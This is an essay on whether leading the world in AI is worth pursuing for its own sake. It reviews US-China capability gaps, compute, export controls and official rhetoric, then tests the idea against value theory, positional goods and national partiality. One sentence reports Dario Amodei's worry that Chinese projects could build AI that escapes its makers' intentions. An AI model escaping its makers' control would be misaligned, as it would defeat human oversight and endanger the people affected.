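# Is National Leadership in AI Worth Pursuing for Its Own Sake?

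## What it means for a country to lead in AI

Governments now compete over artificial intelligence (AI) much as they once competed over steel, shipping and spaceflight. In 2017 China's government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025 the White House published a plan for winning what it called a race for global dominance. The usual reasons for wanting to lead are the possible benefits: safety from attack, higher incomes, new medicines, and a say in how the rest of the world uses the technology. If a country had the best AI in the world, but its people were exactly as safe, rich, healthy and free as if they had come second, would the lead still be worth having?

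Anyone who thinks a lead in AI is not worth pursuing for its own sake thinks it has only instrumental value, which comes from what it brings about, and no final value, which it would have in itself. On that view, a country can give up more for a lead than the lead is worth, and whether to pursue one depends largely on its kind and size.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and processing power used to train and run them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence would greatly exceed them. Chip export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad. The United States applies them to China, whose AI companies need chips that American firms design. Those companies can make up part of the shortfall in compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers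 of a more capable one. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model and anyone can then run or alter it.

### The things a country can lead in

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, divides the competition with China into four fronts. Intelligence is about which countries develop the most capable models, domestic adoption is about which put AI to work best in business and government, and global distribution is about whose AI systems the world economy runs on. Resilience is a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval from AI. Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects capability to drive adoption and sales, but it acknowledges that China could make up for weaker models by integrating them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

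Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND had counted five races a year earlier in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The first is the race to innovate, with AGI as the prize. The second is to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the third is to bring it into the economy. The fourth is to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries build on. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want all countries to avoid. They judged the United States narrowly ahead in the first race and in a much weaker position elsewhere. For instance, China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and American investment abroad goes mostly to wealthy partners, which leaves an opening for Chinese suppliers in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

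The two accounts differ on how quickly a government can put a new model to military use. Anthropic expects a government that controls a new model to field the model's military capabilities within weeks. Kahl and Mitre describe American security agencies that lack early access to the latest models, buy slowly and resist changing how they work. If Kahl and Mitre are right, the country with the best model may wait a long time for a military advantage, and a rival with a slightly worse model could gain one first if its military adopts AI faster.

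On other measures, the lead is already split between the United States and China. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, put the United States ahead in models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment, and China ahead in research publications and robots. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to 7 October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting this. Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, reports that large businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. These reports could both be true, because OpenRouter's customers are only one group of AI users. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams,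 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper, open models.

Knowing which country leads in AI is not enough without knowing what kind of advantage it has. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks whether the advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), whether countermeasures can defeat it, and whether it will outlast the next model release. His example is a China that could break into American weapons systems while American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. That would be a grave problem, and no less grave if the United States still ranked first on every general leaderboard.

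National rankings leave these questions unanswered because they reduce everything to one position per country. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, examined several and judged them an "imperfect scorecard". One index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, used ten equally weighted indicators, so having a national AI strategy counted as much as the rate of internet use. Seven of the ten came from other indexes. Some rankings counted "AI players" without separating a leading research university from a small start-up. Others took their figures on skills from LinkedIn, which relies on people's descriptions of their own abilities and is more popular in some countries than in others. Index makers can fix these flaws, but they will always have to decide how to weigh unlike things, such as robots and research papers, against each other. Chatham House also found that many states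 had made climbing the rankings a matter of policy, which is about as close as governments come to pursuing rank for its own sake.

### Whose lead it is

When people say that America leads in AI, they mostly mean that a few American companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models, own them and decide who may use them. In April 2026, when Anthropic had a model that could find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, the company gave it to partners it chose. Companies also hold the compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

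The Chinese contenders are also companies, and Z.ai sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They have less freedom from their government. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, observes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the companies' leaders cannot forget how Beijing brought the entrepreneur Jack Ma under control. Beijing also wants the companies to buy Chinese chips when they would rather have Nvidia's.

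The American lead also depends partly on other countries. Anthropic credits the compute advantage to firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, and Wang notes that many researchers in American labs come from China. Dutch and Taiwanese people can therefore claim some share in the lead. An American with no stake in the AI companies may benefit little from it except through taxes, jobs, public services or defence.

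### How far ahead the United States is

In an essay from 12 November 2026, Wang puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. He once thought China was better placed in the long run but changed his mind, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening. Anthropic cites an analysis with a more lopsided comparison, in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures compare two manufacturers' annual output, while Wang's ratio compares the compute each country has, including foreign chips that Chinese firms bought, rented or smuggled.

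For models, the most direct official measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which runs the models itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months before it, in February 2026. Two months before that assessment, CAISI had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

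In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which produces the visible part of websites and apps. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying that China had caught up at the frontier. But a joint British and American government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well below the latest frontier models in cyber work. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind the frontier overall and guessed six.

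The estimates differ so much partly because they use different tests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of problems modelled on a high-school mathematics competition, and it got 98.6% right, between the scores of two leading American models. In an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2's best attempts passed about 42% of the hidden checks, against 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When every model gets close to full marks, the gap between them looks tiny, even if it would be large on harder work.

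There is reason to be wary of percentages as a measure of the gap between countries. Stanford's index had the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April 2026. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at about 15% early in the year and 9% in May. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the firm's June figure, and China Daily reported about 3% in October. The trend from 15% to 3% is informative because the same firm produced all four figures. But a 3% gap doesn't show how long China would need to catch up, or what an American model can do that a Chinese one can't.

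A gap measured in months is easier to picture, but it also depends on method. Because companies release models at intervals, a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can count from the nearest American model above the Chinese model's score, count from the nearest one below it, or fit trend lines to both countries' models. Each method gives a different gap.

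The research group Epoch AI has the longest record, an index that combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the Washington think tank SCSP, Epoch's chart shows the gap in scores falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rising to 9 that November. The study later lists scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3.

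Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. At that rate, a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. Progress seems to have quickened since. Mowshowitz writes that the gap is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." For 2026, Epoch AI equates an eight-point gap between open and closed models with about four months, which would make five points equal to about two and a half months.

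Together, the tests since the summer are consistent with a U.S. lead of roughly four to nine months in general capability. The claims of parity rest on narrower evidence. A single number of months also covers both what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, data and talent and what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the two.

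American efforts to cut off that second supply have begun to have an effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai failed to release its next flagship in November as planned, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects that losing such access entirely would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. The gap could well be wider by mid-2027.

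### How leading became an official aim

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its national AI plan in July 2017 with three dates in it: level with the leading countries by 2020, major breakthroughs by 2025, and the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council gave reasons, among them economic growth, better public services and national security. Still, the 2030 target is a rank, and a country could in principle have all the benefits without it. (How well the plan describes China's aims today is a separate matter.)

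The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, helped shape the American view of what it means to lead in AI. Its final report, published in 2021 under its chair Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commissioners wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. They argued mostly that leading would serve defence and prosperity, so they too saw the lead as a means, but they defined the goal by how far the United States was ahead of China.

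The language became more forceful with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening, where the White House describes a "race to achieve global dominance". The White House then argues that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the technology's standards worldwide and gain both economically and militarily. This short argument appeals to the benefits of leading, but it ties them to having the biggest ecosystem rather than the best model. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House simply calls it imperative to win, as the country won the space race. The plan also made CAISI responsible for tracking the competition. NIST, its parent agency, says CAISI must assess the capabilities of American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition.

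The reasons officials gave alongside the plan varied widely in quality. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined victory as market share, without naming a benefit: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." Vice President Vance did name a harm, warning that Americans could end up dependent on Chinese AI if they paused. Advertisements against state-level AI laws warned only against letting China "get the upper hand".

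USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, opens by saying that the contest over AI will shape the global balance of power for decades. It values leadership for the power it brings but doesn't say what the power is for. Anthropic's paper makes the fullest attempt to justify leading. It argues that a democratic lead would limit automated repression, protect against attack and leave room for safety work, and that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would gain commercially from the controls it recommends on Chinese rivals, which is a reason to check its premises but not to dismiss them.

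"The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that he ranked this above concerns about safety and jobs. Bessent asserted this ranking without arguing for it, but he did offer one benefit of leading. He said China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, and concluded that the country had to stay ahead. In September, in an essay that Bauschard quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Amodei argued that Chinese projects would run risks with AI that escapes its makers' intentions, which American companies were careful to prevent, and that even if those projects avoided such accidents,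 they could come to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

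## Whether being first has value of its own

Officials who support an AI lead usually point to something else it would bring, such as security or growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* says that explanations of this kind eventually reach something whose goodness doesn't derive from anything else. For example, someone might say that helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and that meeting their needs is good because it makes them happy. Whatever is good for its own sake has final value, and the means to it have instrumental value. A thing can have both, as health probably does, since people want to be well for its own sake and also need to be well to work.

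An AI lead could clearly have instrumental value. It is harder to say whether it could also come at the end of the chain.

For a long time, most moral philosophers assumed that a thing could be good for its own sake only because of what it is like in itself. On that assumption, leading in AI could not be good for its own sake, because a country leads only in relation to others. The same American model would be ahead if Chinese models were weaker and behind if they were stronger.

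Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that the old assumption confuses two ideas. They reserve the term intrinsic value for value that depends on a thing's internal properties. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and they think it can depend on the thing's relations to other things. Their example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers value the dress because it was hers, which is a fact about its history, not its cloth. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that a wish to feel connected to Diana may explain how the admirers came to value the dress, but they deny that people who idolise her simply find it useful. Similarly, people can value a wilderness because no human has touched it, even if they could never go there.

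If this is right, an AI lead could have final value even though it is a relation between countries, but whether it does is a separate question.

### Two worlds that differ only in who leads

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something has value of its own by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. A lead requires at least two countries, so the test has to be adapted to compare two whole worlds. In one, American laboratories are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and in the other they are eight months behind. People are equally safe, rich and free in both worlds, and the same medicines arrive in the same years. Power is spread in the same way among states, companies and citizens, and neither government can use its position to coerce anyone. Is either world better?

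Many people will immediately prefer one of the two worlds. An American who picks the first may be thinking that China's government would use a lead to watch or threaten people. That worry is serious, but it is about consequences that the description of the two worlds rules out. The same is true of a Chinese citizen's fear that the United States would use a lead to hold China back. With both fears set aside, the only remaining reason to prefer one world seems to be attachment to one's own country, so someone in Nairobi or Lima would have no reason to prefer either. Whether people may act on such attachment is a separate question.

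Pride complicates the comparison a little, because Americans would be prouder in the world where the United States leads, and Chinese people in the world where China does. But if pride matters because it makes people happy, it belongs with the other benefits of leading, and the lead is again a means to those benefits.

A lead might also be good for a country without making the world better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain's health, which is good for the villain but may be bad overall. Perhaps coming first is good for Americans in this sense, even if they get nothing else from it. But then it would be good for Chinese people in the same sense, and an outsider would still have no obvious reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one.

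There is a more general reason to expect that, if leading is good simply as leading, a Chinese lead is as good as an American one. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen hold that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on qualities that other things could share, not on its being that particular thing. They derive this from universalizability, the principle that like cases call for like judgments, and the principle seems to apply to final value too. So a lead can't be valuable just because it is America's. Its value would have to come from some quality of America, such as its elections or courts, and a lead held by any other country with that quality would be just as valuable. People do argue from such qualities, but mostly because they expect a country with elections and courts to use a lead better.

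In a third world, the two countries are level and everything else is the same. Anyone who thinks leading is good in itself should find this world worse than the other two, because neither country leads, but it is hard to see what would be lost.

A defender of final value could object that comparing worlds is the wrong way to look for it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that Diana's dress makes the world a better place, though they think people can rightly value the dress for its own sake. Drawing on the philosopher Marcia Baron, they suggest that we should produce as much as possible of some valuable things but cherish or protect others. An AI lead might be something for a nation to cherish, like a family heirloom, and ranking worlds would then miss its value.

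Philosophers disagree about whether a ranking of worlds would miss the value of such things. Shelly Kagan thinks that the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation makes the world richer. But even if Kagan is wrong, a lead is unlike a pen or a dress, because it is the fact that one country's AI is ahead of another's. The doubt about Diana's dress was whether an object can be valuable when the fact that it exists is not. That doubt doesn't arise for a lead, since there is no object whose value could differ from the value of the fact. Moore's test would remove the relation between the countries, but comparing worlds keeps it, since each world contains both countries and the distance between them.

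Cherishing is also a poor guide to the decisions governments face. Miles Tucker observes in *From an Axiological Standpoint* that theories of value have traditionally ranked lives, outcomes and worlds, whereas things like pens and dresses may call for respect or care. A government deciding whether to spend billions on getting ahead is choosing between outcomes. People who treasure Diana's dress don't think she should have bought more dresses. If a lead were valuable in that way, its value might give the leading country a reason to look after it, but would give countries that were behind no reason to catch up.

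In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker goes further and argues that these objects have sentimental rather than final value. Diana's dress matters because of how she lived, and it would have a different value if she had been a villain, so its value depends on the value of something else. If an AI lead is like the dress, its value also comes from something else, most obviously a national achievement.

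### The worth of getting there first

The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves is one of the most comprehensive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it includes power, experiences of achievement, good reputation, honour and esteem. A country that built the world's best AI could claim some of each.

In July 1969 two Americans walked on the Moon while hundreds of millions of people watched. The rocks they brought back were useful to geologists, but most people who admire the landing do so because it was extremely difficult and it worked. When the White House compares winning in AI to winning the space race, it can draw on that admiration.

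If a Soviet crew had landed on the Moon in June 1969 and the American mission had then gone exactly as it did, the United States would not have been first, but its engineering would have been just as good and its astronauts just as brave. Many Americans would have been disappointed, and history books would give the landing less space, yet it is hard to believe that the achievement would have been much smaller.

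President Kennedy, who set the goal of landing on the Moon, cared a great deal about being first. In a White House meeting that he recorded in November 1962, he told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space, and that the spending made sense only as a way to beat the Soviet Union. He said he wanted to beat the Soviets because they had made space a test of the two political systems. So even in the best example of national prestige, the president wanted to be first because of what it would prove about those systems.

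Being first can add value to an achievement, because whoever does something first has no method to copy and may not even know that it can be done. A mathematician who finds a proof deserves more credit than one who copies it out. But this credit is for originality and doesn't require a rival. The first people to climb a mountain deserve it even if nobody else was trying. Climbers from any country can earn it, and the world gets its first ascent whichever country they come from.

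A lead in AI can be lost, like a speed record. Neil Armstrong will always be the first person to have walked on the Moon, but a country that is four to nine months ahead in AI stays ahead only until it slows down or the others speed up, and next year's comparison will be between different models. A country could achieve several lasting firsts within AI without leading overall. It is also harder to say whose achievement an AI lead is. American taxpayers paid for the Moon programme and their representatives could have cancelled it, whereas the American AI lead belongs mostly to private companies that rely on foreign researchers and suppliers.

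Some people want rank for itself, apart from any achievement. Some governments seem to want it too, since Chatham House found many that had made climbing AI rankings a matter of policy. But the fact that they value rank doesn't show that it is valuable. Philosophers illustrate this with an evil demon who threatens to make people suffer unless they value him for his own sake. People would have an excellent reason to value the demon, but that wouldn't make him valuable. Similarly, a government might have good reasons to encourage pride in coming first, perhaps because proud citizens cooperate more readily. But these benefits of pride wouldn't show that first place is worth being proud of.

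Some philosophers think that desires can give things value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain how this could work by comparing it to chess. Human conventions make some chess moves legal, but whether a given move is legal depends on the pieces and the board. Similarly, people's desires might make a lead valuable, even though its value depends on features of the lead itself. On that view, if Americans want their country to be first for its own sake, their desire gives an American lead some final value. But Chinese, Indian and French people can want the same for their own countries, and only one country can be first.

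Scholars of foreign policy have had a similar argument about power in general. A state has primacy when it is much more powerful than any other, and so better able than any rival to influence many issues and states. The political scientist Stephen Walt endorsed primacy for the United States in *In the National Interest*, a 2005 Boston Review forum. Anne-Marie Slaughter, then a dean at Princeton, responded: "Pursuing primacy for its own sake seems odd." Walt replied that every president since Roosevelt had wanted the country to be the strongest because they believed it would be safer that way, and he did not defend primacy for its own sake. He also asked whether Slaughter would rather have several equal powers, or another state as number one.

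Walt's question is fair if those arrangements would have different effects, and he believes the whole world is better off with America on top. If their effects would be the same, his question doesn't support primacy. Slaughter's remark is more a reaction than an argument, but Walt, who was defending primacy, gave her no reason to think it worth having apart from its effects.

### A prize that only one country can hold

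The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) reports that he meant a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as land by the sea or paintings by old masters. Economic growth can give many more people cars but not houses on the shore. For the economist Robert Frank, a good is positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, while the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift include any good whose value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution. Goods like health are positional under some of these definitions but not others, but a national lead that people want for the rank itself fits all of them. Such a lead is a country's rank relative to others, so one country can gain it only if another goes without.

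Competition for positional goods tends to be wasteful. Yvette Drissen's *A Losing Game* quotes Hirsch's line, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." One of Hirsch's main examples is the competition for senior jobs. As more people compete for them, candidates spend more years and money on education, but the number of senior jobs stays the same. According to Drissen, nations can also get into such contests.

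Suppose that first place in AI has a final value of 100 to whichever country holds it, and that the United States and China each spend 30 on coming first, on top of what they would spend on AI for its uses. One of them wins, and the world is left with 100 − 60 = 40. If neither had spent anything on rank, one of them would almost certainly have been ahead anyway, because two countries rarely progress at exactly the same rate, and the world would have kept the full 100. Competing affects which country gets the prize but doesn't make the prize worth more, so whatever the countries spend on it is a loss to the world. A bigger lead doesn't increase the total value either, if being a month behind is as bad as being a month ahead is good.

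America and China can each act in their own interest and still end up with less together than if both had held back. If being first is worth 100, and spending 30 raises America's chance of winning from 20% to 80%, the expected gain is 60 and the spending is worthwhile for America. China can make the same calculation. So if being first does have value of its own, an impartial person should want countries to compete for it less. Only someone who gives extra weight to one country has a reason to want that country to compete.

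There is an exception if the two countries would otherwise be exactly level, because a contest could then create a first place that didn't exist before. It would also create a second place, so this is an improvement only if a world with a leader and a follower is better than a world with two equals, and nothing so far has supported that. A tie is also unlikely to last, since the gap between American and Chinese models keeps changing.

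The calculation also changes if some nations care more about rank than others do. Drissen gives the example of Ana and Ben, who both want to lead their political party. Ana has dreamed of it all her life and Ben cares less, so Ana gains more by winning than Ben loses. Drissen therefore prefers to call such contests win-lose rather than zero-sum. Likewise, the world could in principle be better off if the AI lead went to a nation that cared about it much more than the others did, and the gain could even outweigh the downsides of the contest.

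This would be a strange basis for wanting America, or any other particular country, to lead. It favours whichever people care most about rank. If each proud citizen counts equally, it also gives a large advantage to India and China, which each have about four times as many people as the United States. And the country that most wants to lead won't reliably win, because the outcome also depends on compute and talent. Competition can also leave people worse off overall when the stakes are unequal. Drissen points out that when well-off people compete for bigger houses, they gain a little status but can push prices up until poorer people have to leave the neighbourhood.

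Countries can partly get around the shortage of first places by having more contests. The United States and China already lead on different measures of AI, so each has something to boast about. But Hirsch noticed that some goods give less satisfaction as they become more common. A country that came first in one of fifty AI rankings would probably get little prestige from it.

### When a means becomes an end

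People often come to value a means for itself, and sometimes there is nothing wrong with that. In an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone values a beautifully enamelled frying pan for its own sake, but only on condition that it is useful. Perhaps an AI lead is likewise worth having for itself as long as it does some good. Comparing the two worlds can't refute this, because in them it makes no difference to anyone's safety, wealth or freedom which country leads. But the view doesn't help a government much, because the government would first have to show that the lead was useful. If it then added something for the value of the lead itself, it would risk counting the same good twice.

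It is more worrying when people keep pursuing a means after it has stopped serving its purpose. The physicist Joseph Rotblat believed he saw this happen on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him, he joined in 1944 because he thought the Allies had to have the bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

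In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb. "The whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be," Rotblat wrote. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The project's intelligence chief conceded that a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying was worthless, but still told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. In *Retrospective*, John Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

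Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of the German threat, and he wondered why they stayed. Most often, they said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. But Rotblat believed most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

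Rotblat wrote this account about forty years later and didn't claim to remember Groves's exact words. Some of his colleagues' reasons for continuing were also better than others. The war with Japan was a real reason to finish the bomb, whatever one thinks of how the United States used it, and people can properly continue a project when a new reason replaces the old one. Curiosity and careers help explain why scientists carried on, but no government would have started such an expensive programme for those reasons. The work could outlast its original purpose simply because it was under way and most of the people doing it had left the question of its purpose to others, so its continuation doesn't show that anyone came to want the bomb as an end in itself.

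Governments that want to lead in AI can check whether they have come to value the lead for its own sake. Levi Tenen explains in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (2022) that to value something for the sake of an end is to value it on condition that it can serve that end. So a purely instrumental goal lapses when the reason for it no longer holds. A government can apply this by asking what it would have to learn to stop wanting the lead, or to settle for a smaller one. If it can answer, others can check whether its reason still holds. If officials keep the goal but replace each reason as it fails, they are probably treating the lead as an end.

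Bessent argues that only an American lead keeps China willing to talk. That reason would lapse if the talks led to an agreement and each side could verify that the other was keeping it. Similarly, a government that fears a rival's AI weapon should become less anxious to lead if it gets good evidence that the rival isn't building one. Sacks didn't tie his goal of market share to any benefit, so no discovery about benefits could count against it. We could find out how much rank itself matters to Beijing only by seeing whether it dropped its 2030 target if it could get the same benefits from second place.

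A government might say that it wants a lead as insurance against dangers that nobody can yet name, and that this reason never lapses. Insurance is a legitimate instrumental reason, but people who buy it consider the price and how likely they are to need it. A government that wanted a lead for this purpose would accept a smaller one if a bigger one cost too much or created new dangers, and it should be able to say roughly when it would do so.

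## Whether people may favour their own country's lead

An American might accept that, all else equal, the world would be no better with the United States ahead in AI than with China ahead, and still want the United States to lead because it is her country. Similarly, a father watching a school race can hope his daughter wins while knowing that it makes no difference to the world which child does. If this kind of partiality is reasonable, citizens and governments might have good reason to want their own country to lead, even if its lead has no value from an impartial standpoint.

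This argument relies on reasons that depend on who a person is. If a child is drowning, everyone nearby has a reason to help. If the child is Maria's, she has an additional reason. Philosophers call the shared reason agent-neutral and Maria's additional reason agent-relative. National partiality means giving the interests of one's own nation or fellow citizens more weight than those of others. As McMahan explains in *The Limits of National Partiality*, people who favour their compatriots can still hold that everyone matters equally, but that a special relation between two people gives each of them a reason to favour the other.

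### What compatriots might owe each other

Most people think parents may favour their own children, and most condemn favouring one's own race. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Hurka asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family or one's race. According to Davis's *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (2021), Hurka thinks people may favour those with whom they have done good or suffered evil, and have more reason to do so the more they have interacted and the more good they have produced. Compatriots interact very little, but through their votes and taxes they may have kept up courts, schools and hospitals that did an enormous amount of good, so on Hurka's view they can have some reason to favour each other.

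It is less clear that the test supports an AI lead. Americans' shared history may give them a reason to care about one another's safety and health, but not obviously about whether American models score higher than Chinese ones, particularly as a few companies own those models.

McMahan considers whether compatriots could owe each other something because of what they share, such as a culture or values. He finds this a weak basis, since some members of a nation don't share its values and many outsiders do. Admiration for one's compatriots is also a weak basis. If Americans admire American qualities only because their own culture taught them to, their admiration is suspect. If the qualities are admirable, then everyone has a reason to favour the people who have them. So wanting America to lead because of its elections isn't partiality to America, since a Brazilian could want it for the same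 reason.

McMahan does find two sources of special duties, fairness and gratitude. Compatriots benefit when others obey the law and pay their taxes, so fairness requires them to do the same. They also owe gratitude to the nation that gave them their language, ideas and institutions, and should help it flourish even if it is no better than its neighbours. This gratitude hardly requires them to make their country first in anything, since people in unremarkable countries owe the same gratitude.

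For McMahan, how far partiality may go depends on what it does to outsiders. A parent may buy her child an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children. She may save her own child from danger rather than two strangers' children if she can't save all three. But she may not kill an innocent child, even if transplanting its organs is the only way to save two of her own. The limits on favouring compatriots are probably stricter, because compatriots have weaker ties than families do. The philosopher David Miller, a leading defender of national loyalty, similarly holds that a state may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to secure significant benefits for its own people (Miller 2005).

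By this standard, a government may spend taxpayers' money on AI that helps its own country's doctors, and may defend its own hospitals from cyberattack before it defends anyone else's. It must not get ahead by putting people in other countries in serious danger. Small risks are harder to judge, because nearly everything a country does exposes foreigners to some risk, and a ban on imposing any risk would rule out international flights.

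### The cosmopolitan objection

Cosmopolitans deny that national borders have any moral importance in themselves. In *Is Patriotism Immoral?*, Arneson (2013) examines several recent arguments for patriotism and rejects them all. The philosopher Paul Gomberg went further in 1990 and compared patriotism to racism. According to a summary on the opinion site Townhall, he argued that racism is wrong because it violates everyone's right to impartial treatment, and that favouring people for their nationality violates the same right.

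According to Miklós (2009), in *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice*, cosmopolitans hold that only individual people have ultimate value, that they all have it equally, and that everyone must recognise it. On these premises, an AI lead can matter only through its effects on people. Miklós adds that even if nations produce goods that are valuable in themselves, nationalists still have to show why those goods outweigh the claims of outsiders.

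Gomberg's argument, at least in this short form, seems to prove too much, because it would also make it wrong for parents to favour their children. But the reasons for favouring one's children don't all apply to compatriots. Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, point out that young children are helpless and need particular adults to take responsibility for them. Parents and children also usually love each other, whereas most compatriots don't know each other. The case for favouring compatriots is therefore weaker, though there may still be one.

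Davis thinks national partiality is justified only for certain goods and in certain settings, like the loyalty among members of a trade union. A union member has a reason to back her fellow members in wage negotiations, but no special reason to help them refinance their mortgages. Davis imagines a plane crash that leaves passengers of many nationalities on a desert island. Two of them are compatriots on separate holidays, and he thinks this gives neither a reason to save scarce supplies for the other. But if a ship from their country's navy arrives without enough room for everyone, he thinks its crew has a reason to take their compatriots first. The crew of a fishing boat from the same country would have no such reason, because a fishing boat, unlike a navy, isn't an institution that the nation shares.

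AI companies look more like the fishing boat. They have benefited from American schools and roads, but Davis considers such links too weak to justify partiality, because they would justify it towards almost everything compatriots do. If he is right, Americans may have no special reason to want Anthropic to beat DeepSeek, but they may well have a special reason to want their public hospitals and armed forces to use AI well. The distinction is less clear once the armed forces depend on a company's models.

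Outsiders can also make nationality matter where it otherwise wouldn't. In another of Davis's cases, terrorists attack a beach resort because its guests come from a particular country. He thinks the guests then have a reason to favour each other that they would not have if the terrorists had chosen the resort only for being easy to attack. In a milder way, when the United States restricts chip sales to companies because they are Chinese, people in China who had no interest in a national AI lead may gain a reason to want one.

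### A government as its citizens' agent

Governments may have a reason to favour their citizens that doesn't depend on what citizens owe each other. A lawyer can put her client first without thinking that her client matters more than other people. Citizens likewise pay for their government, and in a democracy choose it, to act for them. On this view, a president who weighed everyone's interests equally, including those of foreigners, would be failing at the job.

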